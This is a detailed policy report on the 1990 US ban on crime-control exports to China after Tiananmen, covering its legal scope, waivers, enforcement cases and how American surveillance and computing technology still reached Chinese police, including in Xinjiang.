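# The US ban on crime-control exports to China after Tiananmen as a precedent for controls on AI surveillance technology

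## What did Congress ban after Tiananmen?

Since February 1990 the United States has, with few exceptions, refused to license exports to China of "crime control or detection instruments or equipment", which includes police gear such as handcuffs, riot shields and fingerprint systems. Congress imposed the ban after the Chinese army killed demonstrators in Beijing in June 1989, and it is still in force. The ban is one paragraph, section 902(a)(4), of the U.S. Congress' *Foreign Relations Authorization Act, Fiscal Years 1990 and 1991* (1990), a law mainly about the State Department's budget. People who want to stop exports of artificial intelligence for policing and surveillance now cite the ban as a model. Others cite it as a warning, because Chinese police obtained American computing and biometric technology while it was in force.

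### The killings and the first sanctions

In April 1989 students gathered in Tiananmen Square to call for political liberalization and dialogue with China's leaders. The protests spread to other cities, the government declared martial law in May, and on 3 June troops moved in to retake the capital. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (1997), a history of American sanctions, says hundreds and perhaps thousands of people were killed or wounded. Congress estimated that at least 1,000 died. Mass arrests and executions followed.

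President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales and military exchanges on 5 June. On 20 June he suspended high-level government contacts and said the United States would seek to postpone new loans to China from the international development banks. Human Rights Watch judged that he acted reluctantly and only after considerable prodding from Congress. Bush explained at the time, "I don't want to hurt the Chinese people", and he credited commercial contacts with having fed the demand for freedom.

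By the time Congress finished legislating, the president had taken nine measures, which section 901 of the act lists. Besides his measures on arms, contacts and loans, Bush had extended the visas of Chinese nationals in the United States, offered medical aid through the Red Cross, held up government insurance for American investors, opposed any loosening of the allies' joint export controls, stopped work on a nuclear cooperation agreement, and suspended the export of satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. Congress itself added the ban on police equipment, which was not among the nine.

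### How an export license works

Most American goods are exported without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides which civilian and dual-use goods need one. Dual-use goods have ordinary civilian uses but can also serve police, intelligence or military purposes. The State Department controls weapons through a separate list, the US Munitions List.

An exporter first looks up the product on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Commerce Control List, which covers goods, software and technology. Each entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security, missile technology or crime control. The exporter then checks each reason against the Country Chart, a grid of countries and reasons. A mark in the box for China and crime control, for example, means the exporter must apply for a license. Officials decide the application under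 a written policy for that reason. If an item has several reasons for control, they may issue the license only if every applicable policy allows it, according to the bureau's *Control Policy*, part 742 of the export regulations.

A product that is not on the list usually needs no license, unless separate rules cover the buyer or the intended use. Suspending licenses therefore stops only the exports that need one.

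### From the House floor to the president's desk

The House took up sanctions first, on 29 June 1989, as an amendment to a foreign aid bill. In the debate (Congressional Record, 1989), members were outraged at Beijing but fairly careful in what they said about Bush. Robert Michel, the Republican minority leader, said he was reluctant to go beyond what the president had done, but he backed the amendment because foreign policy needed support from both parties. Sam Gejdenson, a Democrat from Connecticut, warned that there was "no silver bullet" and that the measure would not change Chinese behavior overnight. Dan Burton, a Republican from Indiana, wanted to go much further. The amendment passed 418 to 0.

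In Brookings' *30 years after Tiananmen Square, a look back on Congress' forceful response*, a former aide to the House subcommittee on Asia recalls that members thought the administration's response was too tepid but had few tools because they could use only Congress's own powers. Export licensing was one of those tools, and the House package covered crime-control equipment.

The Senate also voted to suspend licenses for crime-control and detection equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes for New Curbs Against Beijing* (1989). The suspension was part of an amendment by the two party leaders, George Mitchell and Bob Dole, to the bill that funded the State Department. The amendment passed 81 to 10 on 14 July after ten minutes of debate, and its passage headed off harsher sanctions from Jesse Helms of North Carolina. The White House opposed both the House and Senate versions.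 Its spokesman called the existing policy adequate and pointed to the long-term relationship with China.

Bush then vetoed the first version of the State Department bill, H.R. 1487, on 21 November 1989, for a reason unrelated to China. His veto message (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1989) is almost entirely about section 109, which would have exposed officials to prosecution for using American resources or third-party funds to further certain activities that Congress had prohibited. Bush thought this section unconstitutionally restricted diplomacy. He did not mention the China sanctions. The administration had already threatened a veto over similar provisions on 5 July, nine days before the Senate added its China amendment (American Presidency Project, *Statement of Administration Policy*, 1989).

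The House passed a replacement bill, H.R. 3792, without section 109 on the day of the veto. The Senate passed it 98 to 0 on 30 January 1990, according to *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 314* in Voteview's database of congressional roll calls. That vote was on a whole State Department budget, so the 81 to 10 vote in July 1989 better shows what senators thought of the sanctions. Congress had meanwhile put narrower China sanctions into three other laws, on development loans, satellite launches and Export-Import Bank financing.

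Bush signed the bill on 16 February 1990. In his signing statement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990), he called sanctions mandated by legislation "an unwise constraint" on the president's conduct of foreign policy and noted that he could lift them in the national interest. He also said he would treat one of the seven China provisions, an instruction to negotiate with allies, as advisory. He made no such claim about the crime-control paragraph, which requires the government to stop issuing a type of license and does not direct diplomacy. The act gave him sixty days to report on the suspensions and their effects. He sent the report on 16 May, about a month late (Bush, 1990).

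### The seven suspensions

Section 902(a) has seven paragraphs. Some wrote into law what Bush had already done, as their wording shows. The stop on investment insurance "shall continue", and satellites "shall remain suspended". Other paragraphs introduced new measures. The Congressional Research Service (2003) likewise describes the arms and satellite measures as continuations and the crime-control measure as new.

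| Paragraph | What it suspends | Had Bush already acted? |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | New insurance and financing for American investors from the Overseas Private Investment Corporation | Yes |
| (2) | Money for new activities of the Trade and Development Program, a foreign aid scheme | No |
| (3) | Licenses for arms on the US Munitions List, including helicopters | Yes |
| (4) | Licenses for crime-control and detection equipment | No |
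| (5) | Exports of American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets | Yes |
| (6) | Nuclear exports and cooperation | In part |
| (7) | Any loosening of controls on China by COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls | In part: Bush opposed it, and the act added a duty to negotiate |

Paragraph (3) has an exception for some parts of civil products, which does not apply if the president determines that they are intended for the Chinese military or security forces. Paragraph (4) treats all buyers alike, so a university forensic laboratory faces the same suspension as a riot squad. The suspension lasts until the president reports to Congress either that China has made progress on political reform or that ending the suspension serves the national interest.

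Congress found in section 901 that the Chinese government had set up telephone hotlines and other local communications networks "for the express purpose of identifying and imprisoning prodemocracy supporters". Congress therefore had an example of ordinary communications technology being used in a political crackdown. It still focused the ban on police equipment, and paragraph (4) does not mention telephones, networks or computers.

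### Where the ban gets its scope

The paragraph of the act that imposes the ban suspends the issuing of licenses "under section 6(k) of the Export Administration Act of 1979", the statute that then governed civilian exports. The paragraph names no particular product, and the act has no list of banned goods or definition of "crime control", so finding out what the ban covers means following the reference to section 6(k).

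Section 6(k) originated in the human rights legislation of the late 1970s. In 1978 Congress amended the Foreign Assistance Act to bar licenses for exporting crime-control equipment to governments with a consistent record of gross human rights violations, unless the president certified that extraordinary circumstances justified them. The 1979 act then required a license for all exports of such equipment, except those to NATO members and a few other allies. It let the Commerce Department decide which products to cover, with the agreement of the secretary of state.

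The ban on crime-control exports therefore covers only products that officials have put on the Commerce Control List for the reason "crime control". An exporter needs a license to ship such a product to China, and Section 902 suspends that license, which blocks the sale. If officials never list a product for that reason, there is no crime-control license to suspend, however useful the product may be to a Chinese police force. Officials can widen or narrow the ban by adding or deleting entries, without a vote in Congress.

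This arrangement let the executive branch expand the ban by adding items to the list, so Congress did not have to guess in 1990 what police would be buying in 2020. But Congress set no deadline for reviewing the list and no test for what belongs on it, so the ban grows only if the executive branch chooses to update it.

Section 902 still refers to section 6(k) of the 1979 act, the crime-control provision, which Congress has since repealed. The 1979 act lapsed in 2001, and successive presidents kept its regulations in effect under emergency powers until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The new act repealed most of the old one, including section 6(k), but a transition clause kept the existing regulations in effect until someone changed them. Congress did not repeal section 902. The government continues to apply the ban to whatever needs a crime-control license today, although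 an exporter could argue from the literal text that the 1990 suspension no longer covers anything, because licenses are now issued under the 2018 act.

### What is on the list today

The current entries are in section 742.7 of the export regulations, mostly as bare classification numbers. Matched to the Commerce Control List, they fall into a few groups:

- Restraints and shock devices: handcuffs, leg irons, shackles, restraint chairs and stun guns. These need a license to every country except Canada.
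- Shotguns, buckshot shells and some gun sights. The rules vary with barrel length, and for some countries a long-barreled shotgun needs a crime-control license only if the buyer is a police force.
- Riot gear: water cannon, batons, whips, police helmets and shields, and weak formulations of tear gas.
- Fingerprint equipment: powders and inks, analyzers, automated systems for storing and retrieving prints, and computers for fingerprint work.
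- Voice-print equipment, polygraphs and devices that measure psychological stress.
- Police-model infrared viewers and mobile crime laboratories.
- Software and technology related to many of these products.

Exporting execution equipment to any country requires a license. A separate section covers instruments of torture, such as thumbscrews, and officials generally refuse licenses to export them to any country.

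Nearly everything on this list would have been familiar to a police officer in 1990. The fingerprint and voice entries come closest to modern surveillance technology, since both cover machines that identify a person from a bodily trait. Devices for secretly intercepting communications are not on the list because the regulations control them for a different reason, under a different section.

The 1990 act does not make clear whether the suspension covers software. Section 742.7 covers crime-control equipment and "related" software and technology, but the act refers only to "instruments or equipment". The suspension could be read as applying to the whole crime-control category, or more narrowly, in which case a license for fingerprint-matching software sold by itself might fall outside it. This ambiguity would matter more for a product that consists entirely of software.

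For countries other than China, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews each application to export a listed item separately. It leans toward approval unless there is civil disorder in the destination or its region, or someone might use the item to abuse human rights. An American firm that wants to sell an automated fingerprint system to a foreign police force can therefore quite often get approval. If the force is in China or, now, Hong Kong, officials refuse without considering the buyer. That refusal rests on the 1990 act alone, since section 742.7 does not mention China.

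Another rule in the section covers products that are not on the list. When a product needs a license for some other reason, such as national security, and the buyer could use it specifically to violate human rights, officials must apply the same human rights review. They decide case by case, for Chinese customers as for any others, and may refuse the sale or approve it if they are satisfied about the buyer. Paragraph (4) does not allow them to approve a sale on that basis, even for handcuffs.

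## How can the ban be lifted, and how has it been enforced?

The president must end the suspension before an American firm can sell handcuffs to China. Section 902(b) of the 1990 act lets the president do this by sending Congress either of two kinds of report, and Congress does not vote on either one.

### The two exits

The first way is to report that the Chinese government has made progress on a program of political reform across the country, including Tibet. The U.S. Congress listed five things that the program must include:

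- lifting martial law
- halting executions and other reprisals against people who express political beliefs nonviolently
- releasing political prisoners
- showing more respect for human rights, including freedom of expression, the press, assembly and association
- allowing a freer flow of information, with an end to the jamming of Voice of America broadcasts and better access for foreign journalists

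Congress required only progress and did not specify how much. But a president who lifted the ban on this basis would be vouching for China's treatment of dissidents, and journalists and human rights groups could check the claim.

The second way is for the president to report that ending a suspension is in the US national interest. Congress did not define the national interest, and the president does not have to show that anything in China has changed. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2003 that this is considered the easiest waiver standard to meet in sanctions law. The strictest allows a waiver only if it is "essential to national security interests". The president can also use this route to end one suspension and keep the others.

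There is no waiting period for a waiver. To overturn one, Congress has to pass a new law, which the president can veto. The same section made lifting the ban on nuclear exports harder, since the president also had to certify that China had given clear assurances that it was not helping other countries acquire nuclear explosives. Congress set no extra condition for police equipment. Its statement of policy in section 901 may explain why, since it called for giving the president "the necessary flexibility" to respond to fast-changing events.

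Section 902(c) required only one report on how the sanctions were working, which George H. W. Bush sent in May 1990. The report had to cover any steps China had taken toward the five reforms. A president can keep the ban in place without justifying it to Congress.

### Waivers of the other suspensions

Presidents have repeatedly used the national-interest waiver, starting with satellites. George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton each waived the satellite suspension case by case, according to a 2016 review by the Congressional Research Service. Several of the licenses issued under Clinton caused controversy, and since 1998 the president has had to give Congress a detailed justification for each satellite waiver. The State Department stopped processing satellite licenses for China in February 2000. Congress can therefore make waivers harder to issue after a ban is in place, but the 1998 requirement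 covers only satellites and related items, not police equipment.

Clinton also lifted two suspensions entirely. He reopened nuclear cooperation in 1998, and a week before leaving office he ended the freeze on new money for the Trade and Development Agency, which pays for feasibility studies of projects abroad (Clinton 2001, *Text of a Letter from the President to the Speaker*). Many analysts had expected him to end the freeze before his state visit to China in mid-1998, but members of Congress were then calling for an investigation of the satellite exports.

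George W. Bush preferred narrow waivers. In his *Letter Regarding Section 902 of Foreign Relations Authorization* (2002), dated 9 January, he lifted the suspensions for bomb containment and disposal units meant to prevent terrorist bombings. The customer was the Shanghai fire department, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). On 25 January, Bush (2002) issued another waiver, for defense equipment and services to help Japan destroy chemical weapons it had abandoned in China during the Second World War. A waiver of this kind only allows officials to consider a sale. In the Japanese case, exporters still needed a license, and officials would review each application.

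The 2008 Beijing Olympics might have forced a decision about exporting police equipment. In May 2005 China held its first exhibition of counterterrorism equipment, where more than 200 American and other foreign companies showed products. The Congressional Research Service suggested in 2007 that presidents might consider further waivers for Olympic security. It also warned that the Chinese government tended to round up dissidents before international events.

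On 30 June 2008, Bush signed a waiver allowing temporary exports of firearms for athletes in the Olympic shooting events and of military gyroscopes built into American film crews' television cameras (Bush 2008, *Text of a Letter from the President to the Speaker*). He cited only paragraph (a)(3), the arms suspension, so the waiver left the crime-control ban in place. He told Congress that the equipment would return to the United States after the Games.

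### Has a president waived the crime-control paragraph?

The bomb-disposal waiver is the most likely example of a president waiving the crime-control ban. Bush lifted "the suspensions under section 902" as far as they applied to the units, without naming a paragraph. That wording would cover the crime-control ban if the units were crime-control items, but they may not have been. Today's crime-control list has no entry for bomb disposal, and the units could have been on the Munitions List instead, in which case only the arms suspension would have blocked their export.

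None of the presidential letters described above mentions paragraph (a)(4). In 2016 the Congressional Research Service still listed the crime-control restrictions among the few Tiananmen sanctions that remained. This is good evidence that no president had lifted them in general, but a president could still have waived them for a single product. The same list includes the arms suspension, even though Bush had waived it for the Olympics.

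This suspension outlived most of the others, probably because presidents had little to gain by ending it. Satellite and nuclear companies had large sales at stake, but the companies that needed a waiver from this ban made things like riot shields and fingerprint powder. To help them, a president would have had to declare in writing that equipping the Chinese police served the national interest. Firms selling computers or cameras that were not on the crime-control list did not need a waiver, and a president could use a narrow waiver to help a more sympathetic buyer, such as a fire department. The ban also has no expiry date, so it continues unless someone acts to end it.

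### How officials treat applications

Official accounts differ on how strict the ban is. The Congressional Research Service (2021) wrote that exporting crime-control equipment to China requires a license but "does not carry a presumption of denial". The Bureau of Industry and Security's human rights page describes a "licensing policy of denial" under the Tiananmen sanctions.

The bureau's account is more reliable, because the bureau decides the license applications and the act forbids it to issue the licenses. The researchers may have been describing the general rule for crime-control items. The U.S. Department of Commerce's yearly reports on export controls treated China separately from the usual case-by-case review, including in 1999 and in the *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls*, which cited the suspension in section 902(a)(4).

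### Polygraphs and fingerprint powder

Section 902 bars officials from issuing a license but sets no penalties. An exporter who ships without a license violates the ordinary export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security can impose civil fines and bar the offender from exporting, and federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Indiana Company Agrees to Pay $10,000 to Settle Allegation* (1999) describes an early case against the polygraph maker Lafayette Instrument Company. Lafayette had a 1993 license to export the machines to Hong Kong, on condition that nobody re-exported them without permission, but a shipment went on to mainland China. The bureau (renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2002) held Lafayette responsible as the license holder, and the company paid only $10,000 to settle the allegation.

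The best-documented case involves Sirchie Finger Print Laboratories, a North Carolina company, and its president, John Carrington. The Bureau of Industry and Security alleged that Carrington conspired between September 2000 and March 2004 to export fingerprint imaging equipment, ink and powder to Hong Kong without licenses (*Action Affecting Export Privileges; John H. Carrington*, 2005). Sirchie sold goods to a distributor in Italy, which was to send them on, so that the paperwork would hide their destination. The export declarations also falsely stated that no license was required.

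The bureau alleged 181 violations, which makes the scheme sound bigger than it was, because the bureau charged the same exports several times. For example, it charged an export once for lacking a license and again for being made with the knowledge that a license was required. It listed 25 occasions on which imaging equipment went through Italy, nine on which ink or powder did, and 20 exports to Hong Kong with no mention of Italy.

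Federal agents searched the company in April 2004. Carrington pleaded guilty to one criminal count on 14 December 2005 and agreed to a fine of $850,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (2005). He faced up to ten years in prison, but the court gave him 12 months' probation. He also accepted a five-year ban on taking part in exports. Sirchie paid another $400,000 and kept its right to export as long as it committed no further violations. The two fines totaled $1.25 million, about the value of the goods.

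Officials gave different accounts of where the goods went. The bureau's 2005 order names only Hong Kong, while prosecutors said the plea concerned exports to the People's Republic of China. The U.S. Attorney's Office's later *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* names both. The destination mattered legally because the export rules then treated Hong Kong as a separate destination. Crime-control goods needed a license for Hong Kong, but the Tiananmen suspension did not apply, so Sirchie could have applied for a license and perhaps received one, as Lafayette had.

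Sirchie's largest penalty came later and was not for shipments to China. Between February 2006 and November 2007, Carrington kept setting prices for products that Sirchie meant to sell abroad, which his export ban forbade. In October 2006, for example, a customer in Singapore asked for a quote on 110 sets each of two imaging kits, with "Shanxi Airport", presumably in China, as one delivery option. Carrington wrote prices in the margin. Although this was only a request for a quote, it suggests that Chinese buyers may still have been interested.

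Sirchie Acquisition Company bought the business in January 2008, two weeks before agents searched it again. It accepted $12.6 million in fines, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Fines Totaling $12.6 Million Imposed on Sirchie Acquisition Company, LLC* (2010). The fines were ten times the value of the goods in the original scheme, although the company could deduct up to $1.5 million that it spent complying with export rules. The total included a $2.5 million civil penalty that the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed for ten violations.

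Export Law Blog's *BIS Assesses Maximum Possible Fine Against Exporter* (2010) objected that the civil penalty was the legal maximum of $250,000 per violation and that the new owner was paying for someone else's conduct. The second objection has some merit, but that conduct continued until about two months before the purchase, whereas the blog placed it several years before.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Don't Let This Happen to You!* (2010), a collection of cases meant to warn exporters, lists six cases under crime controls. Sirchie's is the only one that mentions China. The others include exports of cattle prods, mostly to Latin America, and of gun sights to 15 countries. Another company, Armor Holdings, exported handcuffs, riot helmets and fingerprint equipment to 41 countries without the required licenses. The bureau named only three of those countries, so China could have been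 among the rest.

Sentences in the collection were much harsher when the goods had military uses. In 2009, Zhi Yong Guo received 60 months in prison for plotting to smuggle thermal-imaging cameras to China, after authorities found ten hidden in luggage and clothing. Carrington, by contrast, received probation for exporting more than a million dollars' worth of police supplies. None of the six crime-control cases led to a prison term beyond time already served.

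The collection includes only selected cases, so it cannot show how often exporters broke the ban. The small number of China cases could mean that most companies obeyed, or that investigators were mainly looking for military technology.

### Closing the Hong Kong route

The Lafayette and Sirchie cases both involved Hong Kong. The city was a British colony when Congress passed the ban in 1990, and the export rules continued to treat it separately from the mainland after its return to China in 1997. An exporter could get a license to sell police equipment in Hong Kong, and a buyer could then carry it into the mainland.

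In November 2019, during mass protests in Hong Kong, Congress barred exports of crowd-control equipment such as tear gas and rubber bullets to the city's police. That law covered only the police, but in December 2020 the executive branch began treating exports to Hong Kong as exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that China's security measures had undermined the city's autonomy and increased the risk that crime-control goods would be diverted to the mainland. The Bureau therefore applies the Tiananmen policy of denial to Hong Kong too.

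The 2020 change covers the whole crime-control list and every buyer in Hong Kong. Officials made the change through the export regulations, without a new vote on section 902, and a later administration could try to reverse it the same way.

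## Why did American surveillance technology still reach Chinese police?

The ban stops a city police bureau in China from buying handcuffs, fingerprint computers and voiceprint analyzers from American suppliers. The ban still lets it buy facial-recognition software, DNA sequencers and general-purpose servers, and rent cloud computing, which would do much more to help it watch a city.

The table checks each item against section 742.7 of the export regulations and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Commerce Control List* (1996), as the list stood in August 2026. It assumes that the police bureau is not on the Entity List. American firms need a license to supply the foreign organizations on that list, and officials usually refuse to grant one.

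| Item | Does the ban stop the sale? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Handcuffs | Yes | Entry 0A982, restraint devices |
| Fingerprint computer | Yes | Entries 4A003 and 4A980 for the computer, 3A981 for a full matching system |
| Voiceprint analyzer | Yes | Entry 3A980 |
| Facial-recognition software | No | No crime-control entry names it |
| DNA sequencer | No | No crime-control entry names it |
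| General-purpose servers | No | Entry 4A003 counts as crime control "for fingerprint computers only" |
| Rented cloud computing | No | The list covers goods, software and technology, and renting is a service |

*Fingerprint Analysis Equipment*, a Bureau of Industry and Security guidance note for exporters, explains that entry 3A981 covers systems that match unknown prints against a database, potentially of millions of prints, in seconds. Door locks and thumb readers on laptops fall outside the entry because they only check a claimed identity. A general-purpose scanner is also excluded, even if it is marketed for fingerprinting, unless it has been modified for that job. The entry's heading mentions "fingerprint and identification retrieval systems", which a lawyer might stretch to cover face recognition, but the guidance discusses only fingerprints.

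Some of the other four items can need a license for reasons other than crime control. A server built around the most powerful AI chips needs one for China because of regional stability, and the 1990 act does not forbid officials to grant it. The list's entry for advanced laboratory instruments covers certain cell sorters and mass spectrometers, but not sequencers, and crime control is not among the reasons for that entry. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the cloud as "a largely unregulated channel" through which China rents computing power without possessing the chips.

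This has produced odd priorities. *The U.S. keeps warning about China's surveillance tech threat* (Burke, Kang and Tau, 2025) reports that regulators warned sex shops against shipping novelty gold handcuffs to China while broadly permitting sales of routers, servers and AI surveillance systems to Chinese police.

### What American companies sold

That report, from October 2025, was the second of two Associated Press investigations. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), published in September, was the first. It drew on tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases from a Chinese surveillance company, confidential corporate and government papers, thousands of procurement records, and interviews with more than 100 people, including engineers, officials and police officers. Reporters and freelance partners spent three years going through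 the documents, according to the Associated Press' *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role in China's digital police*. The most sensitive documents were classified blueprints and accounting ledgers from a Chinese military contractor that had worked with IBM.

Kang concluded that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state over 25 years, with sales worth billions of dollars. The buyers included police, other government bodies and surveillance companies. According to a leaked ledger, Chinese police bought tens of millions of dollars' worth of products from companies such as IBM, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft to upgrade the Golden Shield, a national program to digitize policing.

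| Company | What Kang reported | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Worked with the military contractor, Huadi, on the second phase of the Golden Shield and on the national fingerprint database | It complied with all laws, and any such dealings were "old, stale interactions" |
| Dell and VMware | Sold cloud software and storage to police, and to bodies supplying police with data, in Tibet and Xinjiang, even in 2022 | Dell follows export rules. VMware's present owner, Broadcom, did not comment on the record |
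| Intel and Nvidia | Helped China's three biggest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras, until US sanctions | Intel follows export rules. Nvidia does not work with Chinese police or make surveillance systems |
| Seagate | Advertised hard drives in 2022 for AI video systems that help police "control key persons" | It follows all relevant laws |
| Microsoft | Supplied server and database software that Xinjiang's police systems used | It found no evidence that it "knowingly sold technology to the military or police" for Golden Shield updates |

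The marketing material is the hardest part for the companies to explain, because several of them advertised in the Chinese police's own vocabulary. In 2019, for example, Dell's official account on the Chinese platform WeChat promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition". A firm can plausibly not know where a hard drive ends up, but it is harder to claim ignorance after advertising like this.

### Predictive policing in Xinjiang

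The gravest findings concern Xinjiang, the far western region where the authorities detained around a million people in camps and prisons. After deadly riots there in July 2009, officials concluded that police had missed the warning signs because they could not identify the Uyghurs whom the state regarded as separatists, terrorists or religious extremists. The region's databases were not connected, so the government set out to combine records from banks, railways, phone companies and other sources. In August 2009, IBM published a pamphlet that cited the riots and offered technology to "ensure urban safety and stability".

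In 2011 IBM acquired i2, a program that helps investigators find links between people in large sets of records. IBM licensed a Shanghai company, Landasoft, to sell i2 to Chinese police. Landasoft later built its own version. One of its project managers wrote in a leaked email that "the platform is developed based on i2," and Kang reported that other records also showed Landasoft had copied i2.

Landasoft's software powered the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the system behind the mass detentions. It worked roughly as follows:

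1. The software combined records from a central police database into a file on each person.
2. It attached tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad".
3. Administrators questioned the people it tagged and worked out risk scores, often out of 100, with deductions for things like growing a beard or simply being Uyghur.
4. Officials decided whom to detain.

In one week of 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and the authorities detained most of them. The technology was crude. A bug once made the software wrongly rate hundreds of people high-risk, and Landasoft's engineers rushed to fix it so that those people could go free. Superiors still told officers that "computers cannot lie".

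IBM said it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, had no record of any sale of i2 to Xinjiang's police, and had barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. The leaked email is good evidence that Landasoft copied i2, but it does not show that IBM knew. Copying also limits what any export ban can do. A ban on i2 could have kept the program from Landasoft in 2011, but once Landasoft had it, the company could supply its copy to the police without an American license.

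### Did the sales break the ban?

Most of the sales probably did not violate the Tiananmen ban, because servers, databases, hard drives, mapping software and link-analysis programs are not crime-control items. Some sales after 2019 could have violated separate sanctions that the United States had by then imposed on several Chinese surveillance companies over Xinjiang.

Fingerprint technology is the doubtful case, since the list does cover it. Besides IBM's reported work on the national database, Kang found that HP and VMware sold technology that Chinese police used to compare fingerprints, and that Intel worked with a Chinese fingerprinting company to make its devices more effective. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance, the license requirement covers a complete matching system and parts unique to it. Ordinary processors and storage programs are not unique to such a system,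 so an American company could lawfully supply much of one without the license it would need to supply the complete system.

IBM's denial fits this distinction closely. The company said it had never sold any "fingerprinting-specific product or technology" to the Chinese government "in violation of US law". That does not rule out sales of general products, or of specific ones that it thought lawful.

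Four practicing lawyers told reporters that sales of this kind could go against at least the spirit of the export laws, if not the letter. The companies denied this. Raj Bhala, a trade law expert at the University of Kansas, spoke of "possible violations" but stressed the word "possible" and said more facts were needed. Kang cites no ruling by a court or regulator that any of these sales broke the ban.

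### Networks, cameras and DNA

The dispute over Cisco, which makes networking equipment, began much earlier. In 2008, leaked documents showed that the company saw the Golden Shield as a sales opportunity. The documents quoted a Chinese official who called Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, an "evil cult". Kang reported that Cisco claimed in a presentation that year that its products could recognize more than 90% of the movement's online content.

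Falun Gong members sued Cisco in 2011. They alleged that it had developed customized software in California that the Chinese authorities used to find, arrest and torture believers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026), whose author had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs. Cisco disputed the allegations and warned of a flood of suits over "legal exports of off-the-shelf goods and services".

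On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the case by six votes to three (Revell 2026, *Supreme Court dismisses Falun Gong lawsuit accusing Cisco of helping China*). The plaintiffs had relied on the 18th-century Alien Tort Statute and the Torture Victim Protection Act. In 2004 the court had suggested that the Alien Tort Statute might support some human rights claims, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett now wrote that this class of claims "is a null set" (Sherman 2026, *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*). In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the decision shut out "virtually every future litigant" who brings such a claim.

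The ruling concerned which claims American courts may hear, so it did not settle whether Cisco's exports complied with the Tiananmen ban. Neither of the two laws enforces export controls. Even proof that Cisco had customized its software for persecution would not have shown a breach of the ban unless a crime-control entry covered the software. But the decision makes export rules more important, because victims have lost one of the few other ways to hold an American supplier accountable.

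As Beijing prepared for the 2008 Olympics, cameras and face recognition raised the same difficulty. That year the Commerce Department asked for public comment on adding "biometric devices" and "integrated security systems" to its controls. Biometric devices identify people from bodily traits, so the change could have covered face recognition and perhaps whole camera networks. It was not in place for the Olympics, and the department ran out of time to make it before the Obama administration took office.

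Thermo Fisher Scientific, an American biotechnology company, sold DNA sequencers to police in Xinjiang. In 2019 it said it would stop selling its human-identification equipment there, although the ban did not require it to. The company still marketed products to police in China, including at trade events in 2025. Until reporters contacted it in August of that year, its website advertised DNA kits to Chinese police as suited to the country's population, including "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans". Thermo Fisher said it follows export control policies.

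### Why officials did not update the list

All these cases depended on what the list covered, and officials could have changed it at any time. One explanation for its gaps is that they organized it by physical product. The entry for striking weapons, for instance, names batons, tonfas and sjamboks (heavy whips). But officials can also define entries by what a product can do. Elsewhere on the Bureau of Industry and Security's list, they define AI chips by computing performance, and phone-interception equipment by its ability to extract voice or data from the air. They could have added a similar entry for software that searches a police database for a face.

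Officials who tried to write such rules said the technology was hard to control because it had so many ordinary uses. Kevin Wolf, the assistant commerce secretary in charge of export controls, began drafting a rule on surveillance equipment in early 2016. He told Burke and colleagues that 99 percent of the uses of cameras, software and face recognition were "perfectly benign", and that banning every camera able to read a face would "blow up international trade". His colleagues thought the draft was too complicated, and it never became a rule. Eric Hirschhorn, who oversaw export controls under Obama, asked whether the United States should stop selling computers to China because one in 10,000 might hold data about a dissident.

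Wolf's point is weaker for face recognition, because the fingerprint guidance already separates a police matching system from a laptop reader, and the same test could separate a police face search from face unlock on a phone. Hirschhorn's point is strong for computers, because a police server can't be distinguished from a hospital's by its description. For general equipment, only a rule about the buyer would help.

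Such a rule would have to deal with resellers, because Chinese police often bought and maintained American products through other companies. Resellers are less of a problem for the Tiananmen ban, which treats a Chinese distributor like any other buyer. They are a bigger problem for products the ban doesn't list, where the only barrier may be a supplier's own policy or a sanction on a particular customer.

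Technology companies also fought attempts to widen the controls. When Representative Chris Smith, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a bill in 2006 to curb their part in Chinese surveillance, dozens of companies stepped up their lobbying. They argued that the computers and routers they sold in China were the same as those they sold elsewhere. The bill failed, as did later ones. Burke and colleagues calculated that the industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars over two decades on lobbyists who reported working on key China trade bills. Those lobbyists also worked on other issues, so the figure overstates the spending on China. Smith and Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, blame the industry's money for the lack of progress. The money was surely a factor, but officials give other causes for the delay in 2008 and the failure of Wolf's draft.

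Meanwhile, the Commerce Department promoted the trade. Its Commercial Service, which helps American firms sell abroad, invited security companies to show their products at a Chinese exposition in 2004. In 2007 the department ran a $35 webinar on selling surveillance tools to China's public sector. Jeanette Chu, who worked at the US embassy in Beijing and helped present it, recalled asking herself, "what is the scary potential of each item?" In 2010 the Commercial Service advertised an opportunity to sell China's central government a city-wide system of surveillance and alarms.

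The promotion and the ban could coexist because they mostly covered different products. Burke and colleagues do not measure how many sales the promotion produced, and companies as large as IBM had little need of a webinar to find Chinese customers. But the department had been telling exporters about the Chinese police market since at least 2004, so a failure to notice what Chinese police were buying cannot explain the short list.

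### What could Chinese police have bought elsewhere?

The effect of a wider ban is much harder to judge. Valentin Weber, who studied Chinese police technology at the German Council on Foreign Relations, told reporters that "everything was built on American tech" and that China's own capability had been "close to zero". If he was right, a wider ban in the early 2000s could have slowed the police down. But German, Japanese and Korean firms also sold to the police, though much less than American firms did, and might have sold more if the Americans had left.

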